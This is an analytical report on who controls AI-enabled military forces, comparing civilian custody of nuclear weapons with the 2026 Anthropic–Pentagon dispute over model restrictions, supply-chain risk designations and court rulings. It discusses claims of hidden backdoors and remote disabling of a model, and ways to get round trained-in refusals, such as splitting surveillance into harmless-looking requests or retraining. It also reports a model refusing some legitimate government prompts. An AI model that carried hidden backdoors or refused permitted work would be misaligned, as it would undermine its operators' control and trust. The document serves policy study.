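Civilian custody did cause delays, although the armed forces had an obvious interest in arguing that it did. A declassified statement by the acting secretary of defense, the Department of Defense's *Transfer of Custody of Atomic Weapons*, calls the transfer of all completed weapons necessary for "operational readiness". With some of the large bombs, the crew had to install the capsule before loading the bomb onto the aircraft. If a base came under threat before the president released the capsules, a bomber could escape with an incomplete bomb, but it would have to land again before it could attack. A practice alert in June 1955 also revealed serious delays in authorising transfers and notifying the custodians.

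Putting warheads on missiles in silos and submarines made the problem worse, because the United States might then have only minutes to respond to an attack. Waiting for a civilian to release a capsule from a vault would have been unworkable.

The Commission lost custody partly because later commissioners fought for it less hard than Lilienthal had. He fought for it because he believed that the first years of a new agency would determine its later powers. Civilian custody ended gradually, through transfers that each looked like a modest extension of the last, so there was never an obvious moment to resist.

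### A model stored on board

A drone that carries its own copy of the model weights is the nearest automated equivalent to a sealed-pit bomb, while one that relies on the developer's servers is more like a bomb whose capsule is still in civilian storage.

The military could try a compromise like the one of 1950, keeping drones at its bases and loading the weights only when a civilian custodian approved a mission. But weights are harder to control than capsules, because a unit that borrowed them could return them and keep a copy. The custodian might therefore lose control after the first loan, whereas the Commission could lend the military a capsule for an exercise, count it on its return and know that nobody had kept another.

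The arming plug is therefore a better model than the capsule. The encrypted weights could stay on the drone, and a separate institution could keep a small physical device containing the key. Copying the key out of the device would have to be very difficult, and so would replacing the chip that checks for it, which is the swapping problem Petrie and colleagues describe.

In the 1960s the United States adopted a version of this idea for nuclear weapons. Weapons with sealed pits were complete, so anyone who seized one had everything in it. In October 1961 a report from the weapons laboratory Sandia discussed the danger of deliberate unauthorised use, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The government began fitting weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without a code. A code can travel much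 faster than a capsule, so the locks restored some central control with less loss of readiness. An operating licence for a drone's chip would work similarly.

Armed forces would ask for exceptions, probably starting with air defence, where the warning time is shortest. In 1956 Eisenhower gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons to defend the United States against air attack. Requiring the key only for operations inside the country, as with a judge's signature, would remove most of the need for exceptions. The arrangement should not include an automatic transfer in an emergency, since a ruler planning a coup could declare an emergency to trigger it.

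### One president over both

The Commission and the armed forces answered to the same president. The division could make it harder for a general to start a nuclear war without permission, but it gave the Commission no lawful way to stop the president. Truman himself refused to give the armed forces custody in 1948, and he did not need the Commission's agreement when he changed his mind in 1951. Dean learned of the decision after Truman had made it. He came away believing that Truman would consult the Commission before using the weapons, though it could not veto their use.

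This weakness is fatal to any safeguard against a self-coup. If four executive agencies separately controlled the weights, firmware, chips and maintenance of an automated force, the president could combine them by signing four orders. Individual officials might refuse an unlawful order or resign in protest, but they might also do so in an undivided system.

It is harder to judge whether civilian custody did much to restrain the military, because no officer is known to have tried to take the bombs. Wellerstein suspects that it helped in the early years by encouraging leaders to treat the bomb as something special, and that a more cavalier attitude could have been disastrous. This is plausible, but Truman might have been just as cautious if the Army had kept the bombs.

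Congress never held a weapon, but it provides the best evidence for an outside check. The 1946 Act had also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses. In late 1959 the committee asked for a delay in a programme involving Genie air defence rockets, apparently for an ally's aircraft, and the programme ran out of money the following summer. From 1958 Congress could also block military agreements on nuclear cooperation by passing a resolution within 60 days.

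These powers were useful only when the committee knew what was happening. Some of its members toured Europe in late 1960 and found American nuclear weapons aboard allied aircraft on alert. They doubted that this was legal and complained that the Defense Department had not told them in time. Their report recommended permissive action links for all the weapons in NATO Europe, and it reached the new Kennedy administration during the administration's review of nuclear policy. A holder that answered to Congress could have gone further and refused to release the weapons.

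### The division that survived

The military now has the finished weapons, but it still does not make the warheads. An agreement of January 1953 divided their development and production between the Commission and the Defense Department, and Stevens found this division essentially unchanged almost half a century later. Congress abolished the Commission in the 1970s, and its weapons work eventually passed to the Department of Energy, which a 1977 law created to bring together most of the government's energy programmes (Anders, Holl and colleagues, *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program*, 1983). Today the department's National Nuclear Security Administration designs and builds the warheads that the military deploys.

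The 1967 agreement left the Commission responsible for quality testing, major modifications, replacing parts that wear out and retiring old weapons. Similar work continues today. For one recent weapon, technicians at the Pantex plant in Texas will take apart units chosen at random from the stockpile, and Sandia will test the components, according to ScienceBlog.

This division was not always secure. In 1952 the dispute over who should do what slowed the work, and one proposal would have taken the arming and fuzing systems away from the Commission. In 2009 President Obama asked his budget office to study moving the whole weapons programme to the Defense Department (Lanouette 2009, *Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons*), but the programme stayed where it was.

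Divided production probably lasted because it does not interfere with using the weapons. A bomber crew may not have hours to wait for a capsule, but nobody builds a new warhead during an attack. Moving production would also be expensive and disruptive, since the laboratories and plants have decades of specialised experience. Transferring custody of finished bombs was much easier, particularly when soldiers were already guarding them. The military also has little reason to object when another department pays for its warheads.

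The same features make control over production a weak veto. If the Energy Department stopped work tomorrow, the military could still use its existing weapons, which would degrade slowly as parts aged. Many warheads, for example, use tritium, a radioactive gas, half of which decays in about 12 years. A stoppage might matter in a long dispute over arms policy, but it would be irrelevant to a coup.

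## Model weights: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Once an AI company has delivered its model weights to the military, it can withhold only future weights, just as the Energy Department can withhold only future warheads. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over how much power this leaves the company. The Pentagon said that Anthropic could interfere with its AI model, Claude, and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. One court found the label unlawful and another upheld it.

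The dispute is a useful test because a developer openly refused to let its government use a model for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, both of which would help a leader carry out a self-coup. However, Claude is a general-purpose model, and the dispute did not involve an automated force.

### A contract with two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, which it got through other companies' platforms, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out what neither side disputed. (The order calls the Pentagon the Department of War, the name the administration adopted in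 September 2025.)

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. For example, it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself would identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack and launch the strike. The Pentagon does not seem to have minded at first. After 18 months of vetting, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both restrictions were in force.

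That changed in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal attacks by itself. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

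Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly temporary, since a better model might be reliable enough. Its objection to surveillance was closer to this report's subject, because it covered what a government could legally do to its own citizens. In an essay that January, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in democracies.

On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept that language. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who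 would never hold "any veto power" over it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

### The designation

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He added that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

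A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems on security grounds. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Section 3252 of the code that governs the armed forces covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Congress passed it in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware onto classified networks, according to an article in Lawfare. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

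The laws are similar, but section 3252 concerns what an "adversary" might do to a system, while the 2018 Act concerns what "any person" might do. Neither allows the Pentagon to stop contractors from dealing with a supplier on unrelated business. According to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live notes on a hearing before Lin, the government's lawyer had accepted by July that Hegseth had no authority for that part of his announcement.

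Other agencies acted quickly. The State Department told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the Treasury had removed Claude within about a week. But on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer set a limit of 180 days, and at the July hearing the government's lawyer expected the removal to be finished by 30 September, almost seven months after the order.

### Interfering with a delivered model

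The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden backdoors. If he was right that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude mid-operation, the company had a very strong veto, about as fast as the off-switch that Davidson and colleagues would build into autonomous weapons.

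Anthropic replied with sworn statements, which Lin summarised. Anthropic's only role in deploying a model on Pentagon systems is to provide it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Once the model is running there, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users ask. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

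Anthropic cannot secretly update a deployed model either. The model is static, so it does not learn or degrade by itself. Changing it requires training a complete replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon approves it for use.

Anthropic had an interest in saying all this, since its case depended on the company being harmless. But the Pentagon and its contractors run these systems, so they were well placed to find any remote connection. The government did not rebut the statements, and Lin wrote that it had "backed away" from the claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. When the D.C. Circuit later ruled for the Pentagon, the reasons at the start of its opinion concerned the contract and the restrictions trained into Claude, not remote access.

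Anthropic had therefore lost any technical veto over Claude Gov when it delivered the weights. An off-switch might have given it one. If the Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude, losing it overnight would have seriously disrupted its work, though the Treasury's example suggests that a determined agency could switch much faster. As it was, the Pentagon could keep using Claude after Anthropic's refusal until it was ready to stop.

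Hegseth announced that Anthropic would continue to provide its services for up to six months. Anthropic pointed out in court that the Pentagon was demanding Claude for itself while banning other contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Six more months of use is hard to reconcile with a real fear that the supplier might sabotage the software during a war, though the Pentagon could reasonably answer that removing software gradually is safer than removing it abruptly.

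### What a developer can still refuse

After delivery, a developer still has its contract, the refusals it has trained into the model, and its power to withhold the next model.

| What the developer still has | When it takes effect | How the state can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | When the developer discovers a breach and a court acts on it | Hide the use, or insist on a contract without the terms |
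| Trained-in refusals | Immediately, in every copy | Disguise the task, retrain the model or choose another |
| Future models | When the current model is no longer good enough | Keep using the current model, or buy from a rival |

Only the contract clearly enforced Anthropic's two restrictions. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct way of monitoring compliance. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance on a classified network, Anthropic might never have known.

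Asking about Claude's use was risky too. During an overseas military operation, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about the use of Claude. The public record does not show what the executive asked. The government's lawyer said the executive asked whether the use was right, while Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it. Nobody produced evidence that the company had tried to stop anything, but Michael still cited the question in his memo as a reason to distrust Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation, and said the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

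The Pentagon had a stronger complaint about exceptions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. Under such a rule, approval could come too late, as it could if air defences had to wait for a judge's signature.

Trained-in refusals are part of the weights, so they work on a classified network as well as anywhere else, without a phone call or anyone at Anthropic finding out. A ruler cannot threaten or dismiss them as he could an executive. Of the parts of Anthropic's approach, they most resemble a soldier's refusal. The D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions in Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for instance, the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic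 worked with the government to fix the problem.

It is less clear whether Claude Gov would have refused to help with surveillance or an autonomous attack. A model also has only the information its users give it, so an agency could split a surveillance programme into thousands of harmless-looking requests to summarise a document or match two names. The Pentagon could find the more obvious refusals by testing a model before accepting it. Retraining can often remove refusals, though this requires access to the weights and not just to a running copy.

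Refusals that the buyer does not know about are a real danger, and this became the core of the government's case. At the July hearing, according to Parloff, its lawyer argued that the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check it but cannot do this with an AI model, so each new version gave Anthropic another chance to add an undisclosed restriction. Anthropic's lawyer replied that this is true of every AI company. He added that a saboteur would promise anything and then carry out the sabotage, instead of taking a public stand over two contract terms.

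The reply is convincing about Anthropic, but a state still has good reason to worry about hidden rules in any model, just as Davidson and colleagues worry about hidden loyalties. For trained-in refusals to be a legitimate safeguard, the developer should disclose them and let the military test them. The military would then know which orders the model is supposed to refuse, and would have less excuse to call a refusal sabotage. But disclosure would also make it easier for a ruler to choose a model without these refusals.

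The power to withhold future models is probably the most valuable of the three in ordinary bargaining. The government's lawyer told Lin that the Pentagon needs the latest models. In April, weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced that it would deploy its new model, Mythos, for cyber defence. The government evidently wanted Mythos even while it was defending the ban in court. White House officials talked with Amodei about working together on it, and news reports cited by Lin said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

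But this power works over months or years, and only while the developer is ahead of its rivals, so it would do little to stop a coup.

### Two rulings on the same events

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticising it. She pointed out that Michael wrote his memo after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. Hegseth had also threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, days before he called the company a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

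The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. While the case was pending, the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation, according to MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

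| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Is Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, and nothing suggests that it would sabotage its model | The Pentagon had "ample support" for saying so, because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude |
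| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one before the designation | Yes, it got prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards |
| Result | The designation is unlawful | The designation stands |

The rulings are partly compatible because they apply different laws. A company might be a "person" who poses a risk under the 2018 Act without being an "adversary" under section 3252. But the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to exclude Claude, so Anthropic's victory in California did not end the exclusion.

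The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and the disagreement matters to other holders. The First Amendment protects a company that criticises the government, but on the D.C. Circuit's account it did not protect Anthropic from losing its place for refusing a contract term. On that account, a holder that complains loudly and then signs would be on safer constitutional ground than one that quietly refuses, although a safeguard against coups should protect refusal more than complaint.

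They agree that the Pentagon can choose its own AI supplier, which matters more for divided control. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Anthropic accepted this. Her ruling stops the government from also punishing a supplier that refuses. Even if Anthropic had won both cases, the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude the next day.

### How the court read "manipulate" and "deny"

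The 2018 Act defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product's design, distribution, operation or maintenance, among other stages. The purpose must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or the information on it. Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, and that a company with no hostile intent therefore could not qualify as a supply-chain risk.

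The majority disagreed. It read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.) With these definitions, the argument is short:

1. Anthropic controls Claude's design by training it.
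2. The training makes Claude decline some of the tasks that users ask for.
3. Anthropic is therefore manipulating the design so as to deny a function.

Anthropic's motive does not come into it. The majority wrote that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

The wording of the Act partly supports each side. Judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it, and "sabotage" and "maliciously" both suggest ill intent. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, so it may have deliberately left motive out of the rest. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements indicate that it had different threats in mind.

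The practical argument for the majority is stronger than the dictionary argument. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* correctly argues that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor never intends sabotage. Soldiers whose software stops working during an operation are in the same danger whether the supplier acted out of malice or principle.

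Henderson had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" when the court heard the case in May (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). In her dissent, she argued that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She also objected that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon thinks unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating a covered article".

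Suppose the Pentagon buys a program with a licence for 500 users, and the program blocks the 501st. The supplier controls how the program operates and declines to allow a use, so on the majority's definitions it has manipulated the program to deny its use, even though the Pentagon agreed to the limit and knew exactly how it worked. Henderson therefore seems right that the definitions cover a supplier that openly enforces its contract.

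The definition may not cover a supplier that relies only on a customer's written promise. If Anthropic had trained no restrictions into Claude and had only asked the Pentagon not to use it for surveillance, it would be harder to argue that Anthropic was controlling the design or operation of anything. But the supplier would presumably want to respond to a broken promise by withholding the next version, which might also meet the definition because the Act covers distribution.

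The other limit is that meeting the definition does not automatically exclude a supplier. The defense secretary must also find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The supplier must get notice and a chance to respond, though the secretary can postpone this in an urgent case. A secretary is unlikely to use this process over a 501st user.

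These conditions give little protection to a supplier that has angered the secretary, because the secretary decides whether they are met. Lin found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. The supplier also cannot rely on the Pentagon's earlier consent. Both of Anthropic's restrictions were in force when it won the July 2025 agreement, and eight months later its refusal to remove them helped to make it a security risk.

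### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A group of Catholic theologians and Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

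The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. If the court rehears the case, the most important question for other suppliers will be whether a supply-chain risk requires a hostile motive.

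### Institutions whose purpose is to refuse

Under current law, a holder's ability to refuse is a reason to exclude it, even if it has not yet refused anything, because the Act covers what someone "may" do. A chip designer whose chips stop working without an operating licence would fit the majority's definition almost exactly, because the licence exists to control the chip's operation and deny its use. So would a company that kept the signing key for a drone's firmware and had promised never to sign an update that removed the ban on firing at citizens.

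A ruler could use this power long before a coup. Removing a supplier through procurement law looks much less alarming than sending soldiers to its offices, and it does not require a declared emergency. It is also quick, since Hegseth made the formal determination four days after his deadline, while the D.C. Circuit took more than six months to rule and left the designation in force throughout. A ruler could exclude the least cooperative holder of each part in turn and have compliant suppliers in place before giving any unlawful order.

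Anthropic was excluded, but it kept its ability to refuse in one sense, since neither the Pentagon nor the courts made it retrain Claude or accept the new contract terms. That might satisfy a company that only wants to avoid taking part in misuse itself. But a holder is supposed to stop the force from being misused, and it cannot do so once the force runs on somebody else's model.

Demanding "all lawful uses" also changes which suppliers are left. Suppose that half of all potential holders would refuse an unlawful order, and that the demand drives away 80% of these but only 20% of the others. Out of every 100 potential holders, 10 that would refuse and 40 that would not are left, so the share that would refuse falls from 50% to 20%. With four independent holders of separated parts, the chance that at least one refuses falls from 94% to:

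1 − 0.8^4 ≈ 59%

The numbers are made up, and the effect could be smaller. A company that agrees to all lawful uses has not agreed to help with a coup, which is unlawful, and it could even cite the contract when it refused. But somebody has to decide what is lawful, and in the first few days this will usually be the government's own lawyers. A ruler who has declared an emergency will insist that the orders are legal. A holder that can refuse only unlawful orders therefore needs a court, or another independent body, that can rule within hours.

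Other companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that government contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If a supplier loses its private customers as well as the Pentagon for refusing one term, the next supplier is more likely to give in, which makes the holders' decisions less independent.

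Congress could fix much of this by changing the limits in the 2018 Act. The D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the Act or the Constitution. Congress could add a requirement of hostile intent, or state that a refusal is not a supply-chain risk if the supplier disclosed the restriction in advance and the Pentagon accepted it. Either change would make it harder to label a holder a threat, but the Pentagon could still let the contract expire and buy from someone else.

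To have a lasting veto, a holder needs a stronger position than a supplier's. A statute could require the holder's approval before the military deploys or changes any company's model. The holder might be a public body that answers to Congress or the courts, and it need not sell anything to the Pentagon. The president could not then remove it by changing suppliers. Congress could still abolish it, though, and a ruler might ignore the statute if the machines would run without the holder's approval.

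## Replacing a supplier that refuses, and the case for state control

A supplier's refusal has the most effect when the buyer has no alternative, and Anthropic was close to that position in February 2026. Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), and a senior Pentagon official expected it to be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". But Scientific American reported that within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks. By September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other companies.

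### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main passages of the contract. They let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", nearly the wording Anthropic had refused. The contract contains limits, but most of them depend on other rules.

Under OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, its models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could loosen this limit on its own. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed. The published text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control mentions only "Department policy", without a date.

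The limit on surveillance is firmer. OpenAI added it on 2 March, three days after reaching the deal, and it rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, even with data the Pentagon has bought. This covers much of what Anthropic wanted, but not Amodei's worry that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended, since such collection would not be deliberate.

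The clause on policing probably matters most for a self-coup. It bars the Pentagon from using the models for law enforcement at home "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of troops as police, but the Insurrection Act allows it in some emergencies, and the president decides when to invoke that Act.

OpenAI conceded on the wording but kept more technical control than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates the "safety stack", the filters and monitors around them.

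| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Anything outside the usage policy's prohibitions | All lawful purposes, with limits mostly tied to existing rules |
| Where the model runs | Pentagon systems that Anthropic cannot reach | A cloud, and never on devices in the field |
| Who runs the safeguards | Nobody at Anthropic, once it has delivered the model | OpenAI, which can update them |
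| What the company can see | Nothing | Enough to check for breaches, according to OpenAI |
| Company staff | No role in running the model | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances |

This is odd, because Michael's memo had accused Anthropic of being able to change Claude during a war. OpenAI openly says it can update the filters around its models, and the Pentagon signed anyway. Perhaps the Pentagon minded a supplier's technical control less than a supplier's public disagreement.

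OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. How quickly the Pentagon would then lose the models depends partly on who operates the cloud, which OpenAI does not specify. Who operates the cloud would matter little for drones, because OpenAI itself argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. A supplier to an automated force would therefore have to give up the cloud deployment that makes OpenAI's terms enforceable.

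Google and xAI are the other main replacements. Hegseth's January order applies to their contracts too, so they have presumably accepted "any lawful use" or something close to it. That wording does not specify where Gemini and Grok run, or whether Google and xAI kept any control over the safeguards. Without those details, it is unclear how much either company could still refuse.

### How long the replacement took

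On 10 September the Pentagon's Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven, the intelligence and targeting software that Palantir supplies, had switched "months ago", and he expected the whole move to be finished by the end of the month. He also said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

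Michael had an interest in making the switch sound easy, and he did not explain what the 90% measured. Still, the switch was faster than some people had predicted. In March the head of the contractor RunSafe Security said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI announces a deal for the classified networks | Hours after the blacklisting |
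| Treasury stops using Claude | About a week |
| Pentagon starts moving its operations in Iran to other models | More than a month (a forecast) |
| Pentagon moves about 90% of its classified work | Six and a half months |
| Pentagon certifies a replacement for an existing system | 12 to 18 months (a forecast) |

The forecast about Iran came from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Treasury's roughly 100 engineers used Claude mainly to write code, and a spokesman told FedScoop that moving them to rival products had "proceeded easily". Palantir, by contrast, had to rebuild parts of Maven because it had used Claude to create many of the prompts and workflows.

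Some of the delay came from people who did not want to switch. A Pentagon technologist told reporters that staff were "slow-rolling" the removal, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping for a settlement. Others obeyed and went back to doing by hand, in Excel, the tasks Claude had done. A ruler could not count on a bureaucracy like this to obey quickly, but a more automated one would have fewer people who could delay orders.

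The government also hesitated. In mid-July the Air Force told its largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. Within a month it told them to disregard the order for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model. In June, about six Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the agency (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). But in August the agency was still testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently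 departed official said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

The NSA's exception shows that a supplier with an unmatched product is hard to remove. But the exception let the government keep using the product, so it is not evidence that such a supplier can stop anything. If Anthropic had tried to use this dependence as a veto by withdrawing Mythos, the NSA would have lost a valuable tool for finding weaknesses in computer systems, but a ruler could carry out a coup without such a tool.

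Six and a half months also overstates how long a supplier's refusal would delay a coup. The Pentagon took roughly that long to find good replacements for Claude while Claude was still running. Had Claude stopped overnight, people would have switched immediately to Excel or a worse model. A worse model is also more likely to be good enough for a coup, because crowd control requires less of a model than a war with Iran does.

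The Pentagon will probably replace the next supplier that refuses even faster. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whichever company made it. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the Pentagon's unclassified GenAI.mil platform on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Getting approval for ChatGPT took months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), but the Pentagon will not have to repeat all of it for each new version. An official said the department had integrated a new version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Even if every American developer refused, the state could download an open model from China. American experts estimate that China is perhaps six months or less behind the United States (*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may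 thwart it*).

### Why the state should not depend on a vendor's consent

The Pentagon's wish to be able to replace its suppliers is partly about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that makes itself part of the military's systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The Pentagon likewise said that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

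Amodei replied that Anthropic's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. That description is fair, but it does not answer Thayer. Which kinds of weapon an army may have is a bigger decision than which target to choose, so there is a stronger case for leaving it to elected officials.

In OpenAI's deal, for example, one company and one department settled on a Friday what the military could do to Americans with AI, then changed it by Monday. The change was an improvement, but Congress voted on neither version. If OpenAI's executives had cared less about surveillance, or their critics had been quieter, the limit on it might not exist.

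A private veto might also fail in battle. The American military was using Claude in its operations against Iran when the dispute broke out. Soldiers could die if a model declines a request at the wrong moment, or if a company needs a weekend to decide whether a new use is acceptable. Amodei made it a priority that troops not lose important tools in the middle of major combat. That seems right, but a supplier with this priority will hardly ever cut off an army at war. A ruler who wanted to keep such a supplier would therefore have a reason to prolong the war.

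Private holders are also vulnerable to bribery and threats. A ruler can offer a compliant company a larger contract. Palantir's Maven-related contracts, for example, could be worth more than $1 billion. A foreign government could blackmail an engineer, or an investor could buy enough of the company to replace its board. The holder may also have its own ambitions. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI executives as much as about presidents, and an executive who can switch off the army could make demands of an elected government. Hegseth complained that soldiers would be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", as quoted in Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). That was unfair to Anthropic, which had offered to help with a handover, but it would be a fair criticism of a company that used its veto to make such demands.

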